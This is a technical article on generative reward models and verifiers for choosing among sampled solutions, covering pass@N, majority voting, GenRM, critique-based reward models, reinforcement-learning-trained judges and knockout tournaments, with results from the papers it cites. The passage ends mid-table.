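# Generative reward models as verifiers, and knockout tournaments for choosing the best of several solutions

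## Choosing one answer from many

A generative reward model is a language model that judges an answer by writing out its reasoning and then giving a verdict. Developers use these models to supply the reward when they train another language model, and to pick the best of several answers that another model has written. One way to pick the best is a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares answers two at a time and the winners advance until one is left.

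A language model builds its text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. Given the same mathematics problem sixteen times, it may therefore write sixteen different solutions, some right and some wrong, and one has to be chosen. The model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each solution is a candidate. A verifier is a model that judges whether a candidate is correct, or which of several is best. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and using a selection rule to choose which one to return.

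### What extra samples buy

Suppose a generator solves a particular problem with probability p on a single attempt. That probability is pass@1. One candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, and if the candidates are independent draws, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is right, known as pass@N, is therefore

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p = 0.2 and N = 16, the chance that every candidate is wrong is 0.8^16, or about 0.028, so the pool holds a correct answer about 97% of the time. But a candidate picked at random from the pool is correct only 20% of the time, the same as a single sample. The fifteen extra samples therefore improve accuracy only if there is some way to tell correct candidates from incorrect ones.

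The formula applies to one problem at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula gives only an upper bound, because problems differ in difficulty. If a generator solves half the problems 40% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 20%, but its pass@16 is only about 50%. Researchers therefore estimate pass@N separately for each problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method, which is to draw more than N samples, count the correct ones, and calculate what share of all subsets of size N contain at least one correct sample.

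That paper also gives an early measure of how much the choice of sample matters. Codex-S, a code-writing model, attempted 164 programming problems and solved 37.7% of them with a single sample each. With 100 samples per problem, and unit tests (small programs that check the output) to find a working one, it solved 77.5%. It solved 44.5% when the sample was instead chosen for having the highest average probability per token, as assigned by the model itself. So for 33% of the problems, at least one of the 100 samples worked, but the probability rule chose one that didn't.

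Some fields have a checker that closes this gap. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof mechanically, and unit tests do much the same for code, though less completely. Without such a checker, the gap can grow as more solutions are sampled. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on MATH, a set of competition problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the best selection rule they tried rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

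The models in that experiment are now old, and the gap is narrower for stronger ones. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected 16 responses to each of 150 competition questions from three open reasoning models. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the responses 87.7% of the time. When the most common answer was wrong, the right one was among the responses in 43% of cases. Perfect selection would therefore have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and no method that only chooses among the 16 responses could have fixed the remaining errors.

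### Majority voting

The simplest rule, majority voting, needs no verifier. Also called self-consistency, it ignores the reasoning in each candidate, counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, on the hunch that different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the adjusted probabilities were about equal. Weighting by the unadjusted probability gave only 59.9%.

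Despite its name, majority voting only requires the winner to get more votes than any other answer. A generator that is right 30% of the time wins the vote if its errors are scattered widely enough, but the method can fail when many of the errors agree. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, give the case of a generator that produces the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. Suppose the other 9% is spread thinly across many answers. With 100 samples, the wrong answer leads by one vote on average, but chance typically moves the margin by nine or ten votes, so the result is close to a coin toss. With 10,000 samples, the expected lead is 100 votes against a typical fluctuation of about 95, and the right answer wins roughly 15% of the time. With 100,000, it wins about once in 2,000.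 Its chance of winning approaches zero as the number of samples grows, even though ten samples are enough to include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

According to Bay and Yearick, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer as samples accumulate, so accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems where that answer is right. They measured this on 500 MATH problems with 256 attempts each from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model got only 20% of the problems right more than half the time, so voting often succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the easier GSM8K problems, where at least one attempt was right for 100% of the problems and voting reached 87%.

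Voting also requires answers that can match, and drawing more samples doesn't remove this limit. Even in mathematics, counting votes requires recognising that 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number, and *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes symbolic checkers as the common remedy. For a proof in prose, an essay or a long program, the sixteen candidates may all differ, leaving each with one vote. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, and suggest that it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

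### Scoring and comparing

A verifier can in principle avoid both problems because it evaluates the content of a candidate solution, regardless of how many other candidates reach the same answer. In direct best-of-N scoring, the verifier scores each candidate separately and the rule returns the one with the highest score, so a correct solution that appears only once in a hundred samples can still win.

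Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this approach to GSM8K, which they built for the purpose. They first trained a generator briefly on the problems, because longer training made its solutions too similar. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label. On new problems, they sampled 100 candidates and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved accuracy by about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attribute the fall to a larger pool being more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier accepts as correct.

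The accuracy of direct scoring therefore depends on the scorer. A perfect scorer would raise accuracy to pass@N. The reward model that Brown and colleagues used fell far short of that, even though it ranked high on a public leaderboard for reasoning, and its selections stopped improving at around 100 samples. It may have missed correct solutions that a more careful scorer could have recognized by their reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the generator's solutions that had reached the right GSM8K answer, and the reasoning was also sound in over 90% of them.

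Pairwise comparison requires less of the judge than scoring does, because the judge only has to pick the better of two candidate solutions to the same problem. A knockout tournament is one way to chain these comparisons until a single winner remains. Chen, Pan and colleagues justify the approach partly by presuming that models compare two solutions more reliably than they assess one alone. They say common practice and much evidence support this presumption, but how far it holds has to be tested by experiment.

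### Reward models that output a number

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was a discriminative reward model, which outputs a number for an answer without writing any reasoning. The standard design adds a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, z. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two common ways to train such a model.

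One way treats the task as classification. A squashing function, the sigmoid, turns z into a score r between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the candidate is correct. Each training example then contributes a loss, which training tries to make small:

loss = −log r for a correct candidate, and −log(1 − r) for an incorrect one

A score of 0.9 for a correct candidate gives a loss of about 0.1, while a score of 0.999 for an incorrect one gives about 6.9, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Trained models still make such mistakes. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a word problem in which two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. A discriminative model trained with this loss scored the solution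 0.999, while the paper's GenRM verifier, which first wrote out a check of each step, scored it 0.0015.

The other way learns from preferences. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to the sigmoid of the difference between their scores:

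P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about 88%. Human raters often provide the labels, but one can also train on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

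A score learned this way has no absolute scale. Scores of 5 and 3 give the same probability as scores of −40 and −42, so training does not favour either pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Relative scores are enough for best-of-N, which only ranks candidates for the same problem. But they can't show whether the top candidate is any good, since one of the sixteen will come first even if all of them are wrong.

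Engineers can set a convenient zero point for a reward model by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes shifting the reward model's output so that answers written by human labellers scored 0 on average. Because the same shift applies to every problem, it doesn't make a score of 2 on one problem mean the same as a score of 2 on another.

Reward models also differ in how much of a solution each score covers. An outcome reward model scores a solution by whether its final answer is right. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, which can reveal when a right answer was reached by a bad argument, but training it takes many more labels.

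### Two choices in designing a judge

Two decisions organise most of the work on judges. One is whether the judge writes reasoning before its verdict. The other is whether it sees one candidate at a time, which is pointwise judgment, or two together, which is pairwise judgment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, draw a similar grid, with an extra row for models that write a critique and then output a separate number. Either answer to one question goes with either answer to the other:

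| | One candidate (pointwise) | Two candidates (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|
| **No written reasoning** | A score for the candidate | A bare preference for one of the two |
| **Written reasoning** | A rationale, then a verdict on the candidate | A rationale comparing the two, then a choice |

A judge's training does not determine its place in the grid. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs, but once trained it scores each candidate alone, so it belongs in the top left corner.

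A discriminative model normally returns the same score for the same candidate, so running it again doesn't help. A judge that writes a rationale can produce different reasoning on each run, and its user can combine several verdicts into a better one, though generating the rationales takes more compute. A pointwise judge can score any number of candidates, including one, but a pairwise judge needs at least two, and with sixteen the user must decide which pairs to compare and how many times.

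## How a verifier is trained to reason before it gives a score

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, introduced GenRM, a design whose name became the usual short name for generative verifiers. GenRM gives its verdict by predicting a token, rather than through the added layer that a discriminative reward model uses, so the same model can write a rationale before giving its verdict.

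### Scoring with the word "Yes"

The simplest version, the direct form, writes no rationale. The prompt contains the problem, one candidate and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token:

score = p("Yes" | problem, candidate, question)

The training data are candidates with known labels, half of them correct and half incorrect. Training lowers the same loss that language models are normally trained on, which here comes to

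loss = −log p("Yes") for a correct candidate, and −log p("No") for an incorrect one

The probability of "Yes" is more informative than the word itself because it can rank candidates that get the same answer. If ten of sixteen candidates get a "Yes", one with a probability of 0.97 ranks above one with 0.71.

The direct form is very close to the discriminative classifier. When the model puts all its probability on the two words, p("No") equals 1 − p("Yes"), and the loss becomes the classification loss with p("Yes") in place of r. The two then differ only in where in the network the score comes from. In the experiments, the direct form did about as well as a discriminative model, or slightly better.

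### Reasoning before the verdict

The reasoning form, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), adds a step. After the problem and the candidate, the prompt has the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The verifier writes a rationale that goes through the candidate line by line, and only then comes to the yes-or-no question. The score is again the probability of "Yes", but it now depends on the rationale as well:

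score = p("Yes" | problem, candidate, rationale, question)

Since one run may reach a different verdict from the next, Zhang and colleagues sample K rationales for each candidate and average the scores:

score = (1/K) × [p₁("Yes") + p₂("Yes") + … + p_K("Yes")]

Here p₁("Yes") is the probability of "Yes" after the first rationale, and so on. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. K is 32 unless they state otherwise.

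Averaging corrects for the occasional bad rationale and makes the score more graded. After writing that step 3 is wrong, the verifier will almost certainly reject the solution, so the score from a single rationale tends to lie near 0 or 1, and several candidates may tie at the top. If 29 of 32 rationales end in acceptance, the candidate's average score is about 0.9, and if 20 do, it is about 0.6.

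In the earlier problem about two streaming services, GenRM's rationale quoted the step that priced the pair at $8, marked it incorrect, and recalculated the price as $10 + $10 = $20, less 20%, or $16. The average score of 0.0015 implies that all 32 rationales judged the solution incorrect, because a single confident "Yes" would have raised the average to about 0.03.

In a less clear-cut case, one candidate solution to a MATH problem simplified an equation incorrectly. The verifier caught the error in one rationale, but the average score was still 0.438, so it must have missed the error in many of the others. The discriminative model gave the same candidate 0.827. In best-of-N, a candidate with a score of 0.438 won't be selected as long as a correct one scores higher.

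The rationales can also contain errors and still end in the right verdict. In a problem about a songwriter, the candidate solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and reported that editing took 12% of her time. GenRM's rationale correctly changed the division to 1.5 hours by 7.5 hours, which gives 20%. But it also marked the previous step wrong for not converting the minutes to hours, even though that step did convert them.

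### Where the training rationales come from

A verifier that reasons before it gives a score needs example rationales to imitate during training. People who can write good ones are expensive, so Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write them.

The obvious way to collect training rationales is to have the model check candidate solutions to a problem step by step, and keep each rationale whose verdict matches the known label. This lets through many faulty rationales, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time. The same kind of filter works well when a model is solving problems, since faulty reasoning rarely produces the right number. Suppose the model really establishes whether a candidate is correct in 40 cases out of 100 and guesses in the other 60. The filter keeps the 40 good rationales and about 30 lucky ones, so more than two-fifths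 of the training set would be reasoning that didn't support its verdict.

Their remedy is to make the checking easier. The prompt casts the model as a mathematics teacher and includes, besides the candidate, a reference solution under the heading "Expected Answer", which the model should use to find any wrong step. The reference can be any solution that reached the correct final answer, including one that Gemini wrote itself. If the reference raises the share of properly established verdicts from 40 to 90 in 100, the filter lets through only about 5 lucky guesses along with the 90. (These shares are illustrative, but in the experiments the reference did improve the resulting verifier significantly.)

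Gemini gets the reference only when writing the rationales. The training examples leave it out because the verifier won't have one for new problems, but the format remains. In the published examples, the trained verifier still writes "Expected Answer" beside each step and fills in its own calculation. So it has learned to solve the problem again as it reads and compare the results.

A second filter deals with wrong labels, which occur because the program that compares final answers sometimes marks a correct one as wrong, and because some candidates reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues kept a candidate only if more than half of its rationales agreed with its label.

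For GSM8K, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem. Training on several rationales for each solution improved the verifier. The researchers suspect that each rationale has its own mistakes, and that a model trained on several is less likely to learn any particular mistake.

### Learning to solve while learning to check

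Because GenRM trains on ordinary text, its training set can also include ordinary solutions. Given a problem alone, the model learns to write a correct solution, and given a problem and a candidate, it learns to check the candidate. The combined loss is

total loss = loss on verification text + λ × loss on correct solutions

Each of the two losses sums the −log of the probability the model gives each target token, so the reasoning form is trained on the whole rationale as well as the final "Yes" or "No". The weight λ sets how much solution writing counts, and was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for two simpler tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters.

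Adding solutions to the training data improved verification on every task, for both the direct and the reasoning form, though too large a λ made it worse. A model trained on both rationales and solutions also produced at least one correct solution more often than a model trained on solutions alone. This gain was larger on the word tasks, where a program wrote the rationales without errors, than on GSM8K, where Gemini's rationales contained errors.

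### How much the reasoning added

The verifiers were small open models from Google's Gemma family, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Gemini 1.0 Pro generated the solutions for the mathematics tests. With one candidate per problem, it solved 73% of GSM8K. When a 9-billion-parameter GenRM chose among 16 candidates, accuracy rose to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the competition problems of MATH from 28% to 44.6% when it chose among 32 candidates.

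These gains are measured against a single candidate, and a discriminative verifier would have delivered much of them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) sets the two kinds side by side, reading most of the discriminative results off the published charts. With the single-candidate figures added, the comparison looks like this:

| Test | Candidates | Accuracy with one candidate | Discriminative verifier chooses | GenRM with reasoning chooses |
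|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word tasks | 32 | 5% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 16 | 73% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| MATH | 32 | 28% | 39.0% | 44.6% |
| College mathematics | 32 | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |

The discriminative verifier accounted for between about two-thirds and nine-tenths of each improvement. GenRM added another 2.4 to 8.3 points, mostly from the reasoning, since the direct form was barely better than the discriminative verifier. GenRM's lead was also larger where the test problems were harder than the training problems. In four sets of mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it led the discriminative verifier by 0.5 points at elementary level, 1.3 at high-school level, 3.1 at college level and 3.5 in abstract algebra.

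The word tasks are a favorable test of the method, because the training rationales had no errors. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. GenRM chose almost as well as a perfect verifier would, so most of the problems it got wrong must have had no correct candidate.

On MATH, GenRM with 5 candidates matched the discriminative verifier with 32, hence the claim that it needs 6.4 times fewer samples. That ratio leaves out the compute used to check the candidates. With 32 rationales per candidate, GenRM writes 160 rationales for 5 candidates, while the discriminative verifier processes each of its 32 candidates once and writes nothing. GenRM doesn't always need that many rationales, though. On GSM8K, averaging over two rationales beat using a single rationale generated by always picking the most likely token, and on college mathematics one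 rationale could beat the discriminative verifier.

Training mattered as well as reasoning. Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro, without training it for the task, to judge each candidate using 32 rationales. It did worse than the fine-tuned Gemma verifiers of every size, even though Gemma is the weaker model and learned from rationales that Gemini had written. This is probably because Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote those rationales but not when it judged the candidates.

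### A critique followed by a scoring head

Researchers were already trying other ways to improve reward models with critiques. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes the simplest, in which a separate language model writes a critique of each answer and a discriminative reward model takes the answer and critique together as input. The reward model generates no text, so it needs the other model whenever it is used.

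Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, use one model to both critique and score an answer. The model first writes a critique, then a small added layer, the scoring head, turns the prompt, answer and critique into a number. It writes out its reasoning as GenRM does, but produces its score as a discriminative model does. They designed it for general assistant answers, for which the question "Is this correct?" often has no yes-or-no answer.

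Training has three stages. First, the model learns to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Next, it writes its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replace the originals. Finally, the scoring head learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the model goes on practising critiques:

total loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × loss on critiques

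On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better one is known, the models were more accurate than ordinary discriminative models built on the same base, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the models chose the best of 16 answers to each of 500 difficult user requests. The chosen answers' win rate against a stronger model's answers was 1.84 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 points higher at 70 billion. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct judged those comparisons and had also labelled the training pairs, so this second test partly measures agreement with the source of the training labels.

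The second training stage was essential. When the scoring head learned from the large model's critiques instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points for the smaller model, which would put it below the ordinary reward model. A head trained on expert critiques doesn't learn to score from the weaker ones it gets in use. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which applies the design to models that handle images, nevertheless trains its scoring head on reference critiques. These are expanded versions of explanations that human annotators wrote, because the short originals brought no significant improvement.

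Averaging over several critiques helped much less here than in GenRM. Ankner and colleagues found gains only in RewardBench's reasoning category. These were at most 0.70 points, and were consistent only for answers of one or two sentences. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody filtered the critiques for correctness, which they argue would produce poor rationales on reasoning problems. A separate scoring head also rules out GenRM's joint training, in which checking and solving are the same kind of task.

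### Learning from preferences

GenRM learns from labels of correct and incorrect, which exist only where someone can check the answer. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, trained judges on preference data instead. This data records which of two answers was preferred and contains no reference solutions. The judge compares two answers and names the better one, either immediately or after writing a rationale.

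The paper compares three ways to get the rationales, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), the judge writes rationales, trains on those that end in the right choice, and repeats. The second pairs a rationale that led to the right choice with one that led to the wrong choice and applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes rationales like the former more probable relative to those like the latter. In the third, a model is told which answer won and writes a justification for it.

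The plain filter barely changed the judge's accuracy. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the collection of general requests also used for training, the untrained judge chose the right answer 67.75% of the time and the judge trained with the filter 67.4%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument about lucky guesses, since a choice between two answers is as easy to guess as a yes or no. Learning from failures as well raised accuracy to 73.9%, matching a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs.

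The two kinds of model differed most on unfamiliar data. After training on UltraInteract, a set of mathematics, coding and logic problems, the Bradley-Terry model got about 94% of held-out pairs right and the DPO-trained judge 90.2%. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, which come from other sources, the DPO-trained judge scored 87.2% and the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. A generative judge that gave its choice without a rationale scored 70.8%, below the untrained judge's 76.6%. Here too, generating the verdict as a token helped little without written reasoning.

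A judge trained on justifications written with the winner already known matched DPO on familiar data, but did worse on RewardBench than with no training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would write itself. Another of their experiments supports this. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales reached 62.6% on UltraFeedback, while one that started with GPT-4's and then had further rounds of training on rationales it wrote itself reached 71.7%.

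This agrees with the scoring-head result. GenRM is a partial exception, because its Gemma verifiers learned from Gemini's rationales and still did well on problems much harder than those in training. They may have done well because Gemini received a whole worked solution, which helps a model find an error, while the name of the winner gives it only the conclusion. Neither paper tested this directly.

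### Generative against discriminative models since 2025

Later work has mostly confirmed that generative models do better on unfamiliar data. *GRAM* (2025) reports that a discriminative model did better on test data resembling its training set, while a generative one did better on data that didn't. The 2025 survey also cites results by Khalifa and colleagues, who built both kinds of verifier on the same base model. When choosing among 32 candidates, the generative verifier scored about 87% on MATH, which resembled its training data, and the discriminative one scored about 80%. On graduate-level physics questions, which did not resemble that data, the scores were about 73% and 64%.

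The advantage depends on the starting model, its size and the computing budget. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a set of human preference data, reports a failed first attempt to build a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, and then a successful one from a smaller related model that had been trained to reason before answering. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that discriminative models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only marginally up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that, with a limited computing budget, a discriminative verifier combined with majority voting gave better results than a generative one.

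Scoring by token probability has held up less well than reasoning first. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a generative and a discriminative model on the same preference data. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but most of this advantage disappeared when they used the probability of its verdict as the reward for training another model. They attribute this to the effect described earlier, in which a written rationale pushes the probability of the verdict towards 0 or 1 and leaves little information about how much better one answer is. They got better results by having the judge compare the answers with one another and rewarding each answer for its wins. Averaging over many rationales, as GenRM does, also avoids the problem, but it takes a lot of compute when training needs millions of scores.

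A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test may also be a worse source of rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of short stories that reasoned before naming a winner with judges that only named one. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges supplied the feedback for training a story-writing model, the ones without reasoning produced the better writer in seven of eight settings. The standard of quality was a language model that also gave verdicts without reasoning, and a check with a different model on 80 pairs of stories was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the reversal can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The experiment didn't cover best-of-N, where the generator doesn't adapt to the verifier's mistakes.

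In the same paper, reinforcement learning improved a judge much more than imitation did. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned before choosing agreed with the reference judge on 60.0% of story pairs. Using the plain filter again, to train the model on its own successful rationales, raised agreement to 60.7%, and training it to copy the rationales of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and gave the model no rationales to copy, agreement reached 83.2%.

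## Training the judge with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only labels. The judge writes its own rationales, and training makes those that end in the right verdict more probable. Imitation also requires example rationales, and it teaches the judge to reproduce their wording whether or not that wording helps it find errors. By early 2026, reinforcement learning had become the mainstream way to train generative reward models, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.

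Like the plain filter described earlier, which trains a judge on its own successful rationales, reinforcement learning needs only labels. Unlike the filter, it also learns from failed rationales, by making them less probable. At every step it collects new rationales from the latest version of the judge, so the training data reflect the judge's current mistakes.

### One training step

Most of the judges in this section learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each step, the judge receives a problem and two answers, of which A is known to be correct and B incorrect. It writes a group of rationales, say 16, each ending in a verdict. A simple rule gives a reward of +1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B. The algorithm then measures each reward against the rest of the group:

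advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose ten rationales choose A and six choose B. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97, so the advantage is about +0.77 for each successful rationale and −1.29 for each unsuccessful one. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the successful rationales slightly more probable and those of the others slightly less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

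If all 16 verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal. When the verdicts are split unevenly, each verdict on the rarer side gets a larger advantage in magnitude. With 15 right verdicts and one wrong, the wrong one has an advantage of about −3.9 and each right one has about +0.26. Every token in a rationale shares the same advantage, so when a rationale reaches the right verdict, training makes any false steps in it more probable too.

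### Reward Reasoning Models

Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*, trained a family of judges this way, with 16 rationales per pair and rewards of +1 and −1. Their Reward Reasoning Models (RRMs) always compare two answers and may not declare a tie. The models had no example judgments to copy, but they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a series of open models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's much larger R1.

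The training set held about 420,000 pairs of answers. Existing preference collections supplied 160,000 of them, and GPT-4o labelled another 80,000. The remaining 180,000 came from questions with known answers. Small models answered each question several times, and a program paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Guo and colleagues removed the intermediate thinking from all the answers, leaving only the finished solutions. The 32-billion-parameter judge trained on all the data, but the 7-billion-parameter judge trained without the pairs from questions with known answers.

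To measure what the written reasoning adds, Guo and colleagues trained a second judge, DirectJudge, on the same data and from the same starting model, but had it give its verdict immediately. The two larger versions compare as follows on RewardBench, the set of answer pairs used in earlier experiments:

| RewardBench category | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Difficult chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
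| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Nearly all the improvement was in the reasoning category, where the gain was even larger for the 7-billion-parameter models (from 79.5% to 90.0%). On chat, the judge that reasoned did slightly worse. Taking the majority verdict of 16 runs raised RRM-32B's overall score to 91.9%, but the discriminative model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored higher, at 94.3%.

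The order reverses on questions that are harder to check. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a benchmark that includes pairs of answers to exam questions, one correct and one incorrect, so it measures comparison accuracy, the chance that a judge prefers the correct answer. RRM-32B reached 94.3% on MATH, 80.5% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU) and 67.4% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). An earlier version of the Skywork model scored 46.2%, 55.0% and 44.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

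PPE also supplies 32 candidates for each question. Guo and colleagues chose among them with a knockout tournament of 31 comparisons, pairing the candidates at random. In the versions with voting, the judge ran five times on each pair and the majority decided.

| Judge choosing among 32 candidates | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 67.0% | 56.3% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 56.9% | 46.3% |
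| RRM-7B | 69.1% | 82.0% | 49.2% |
| RRM-7B, five votes | 69.4% | 86.1% | 49.0% |
| RRM-32B | 81.3% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| RRM-32B, five votes | 83.0% | 91.8% | 64.3% |

These gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of the training. The Skywork model scores each answer, while GPT-4o was prompted to choose the best response from a whole set, so the selection method changed along with the judge. The comparison also leaves out majority voting.

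In a smaller experiment on MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, wrote eight candidate solutions for each problem. Besides the knockout, Guo and colleagues tried Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In the full version, every candidate is compared with every other, and each gets a rating based on its wins and losses.

| Rule for choosing among 8 candidates | One run per comparison | Majority of eight runs |
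|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B, knockout | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| RRM-7B, Elo | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| RRM-32B, knockout | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| RRM-32B, Elo | 90.3% | 90.5% |

Majority voting over the candidates' final answers scored 86.8%, and a perfect selector would have scored 91.7%. RRM-32B's best knockout result closed about three-quarters of that gap. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 88.5%, which RRM-7B's knockout beat only when each comparison was run eight times.

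Elo scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than the knockout in every case. With eight candidates, Elo needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair, while a knockout needs 7. Running each knockout comparison eight times takes 56 runs of the judge, twice as many as Elo with one run per pair, and gave almost the same accuracy.

Guo and colleagues also used the judges to train other models. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge compared each answer with four randomly chosen others, and the resulting Elo ratings served as rewards. The model's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA rose steadily, although the training questions came without correct answers. In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on preference labels with DPO. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 18.3 to 55.4 with labels from RRM-32B and to 51.9 with labels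 from GPT-4o, though the uncertainty ranges of those two results overlap.

### DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and J1

Other teams published similar judges in the same few months of 2025. DeepSeek-GRM, from Liu and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, writes its own principles for judging each request before it critiques and scores the answers. These principles might put correctness above brevity for a coding question, and tone above everything else for a letter of condolence. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as more flexible scoring that isn't tied to one kind of task. RM-R1 is first trained to imitate high-quality reasoning traces and then trained with reinforcement learning.

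For all their differences in what the judge writes, DeepSeek-GRM, RM-R1 and the RRMs are rewarded mainly for the outcome of the judgment, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, point out. DeepSeek-GRM's principles are therefore useful in training only so far as they lead to the right result. The four approaches differ more in the data they need:

| Judge | Training in judging before reinforcement learning | Data for reinforcement learning |
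|---|---|---|
| RRM | None | About 420,000 pairs |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 1.27 million examples | 237,000 examples |
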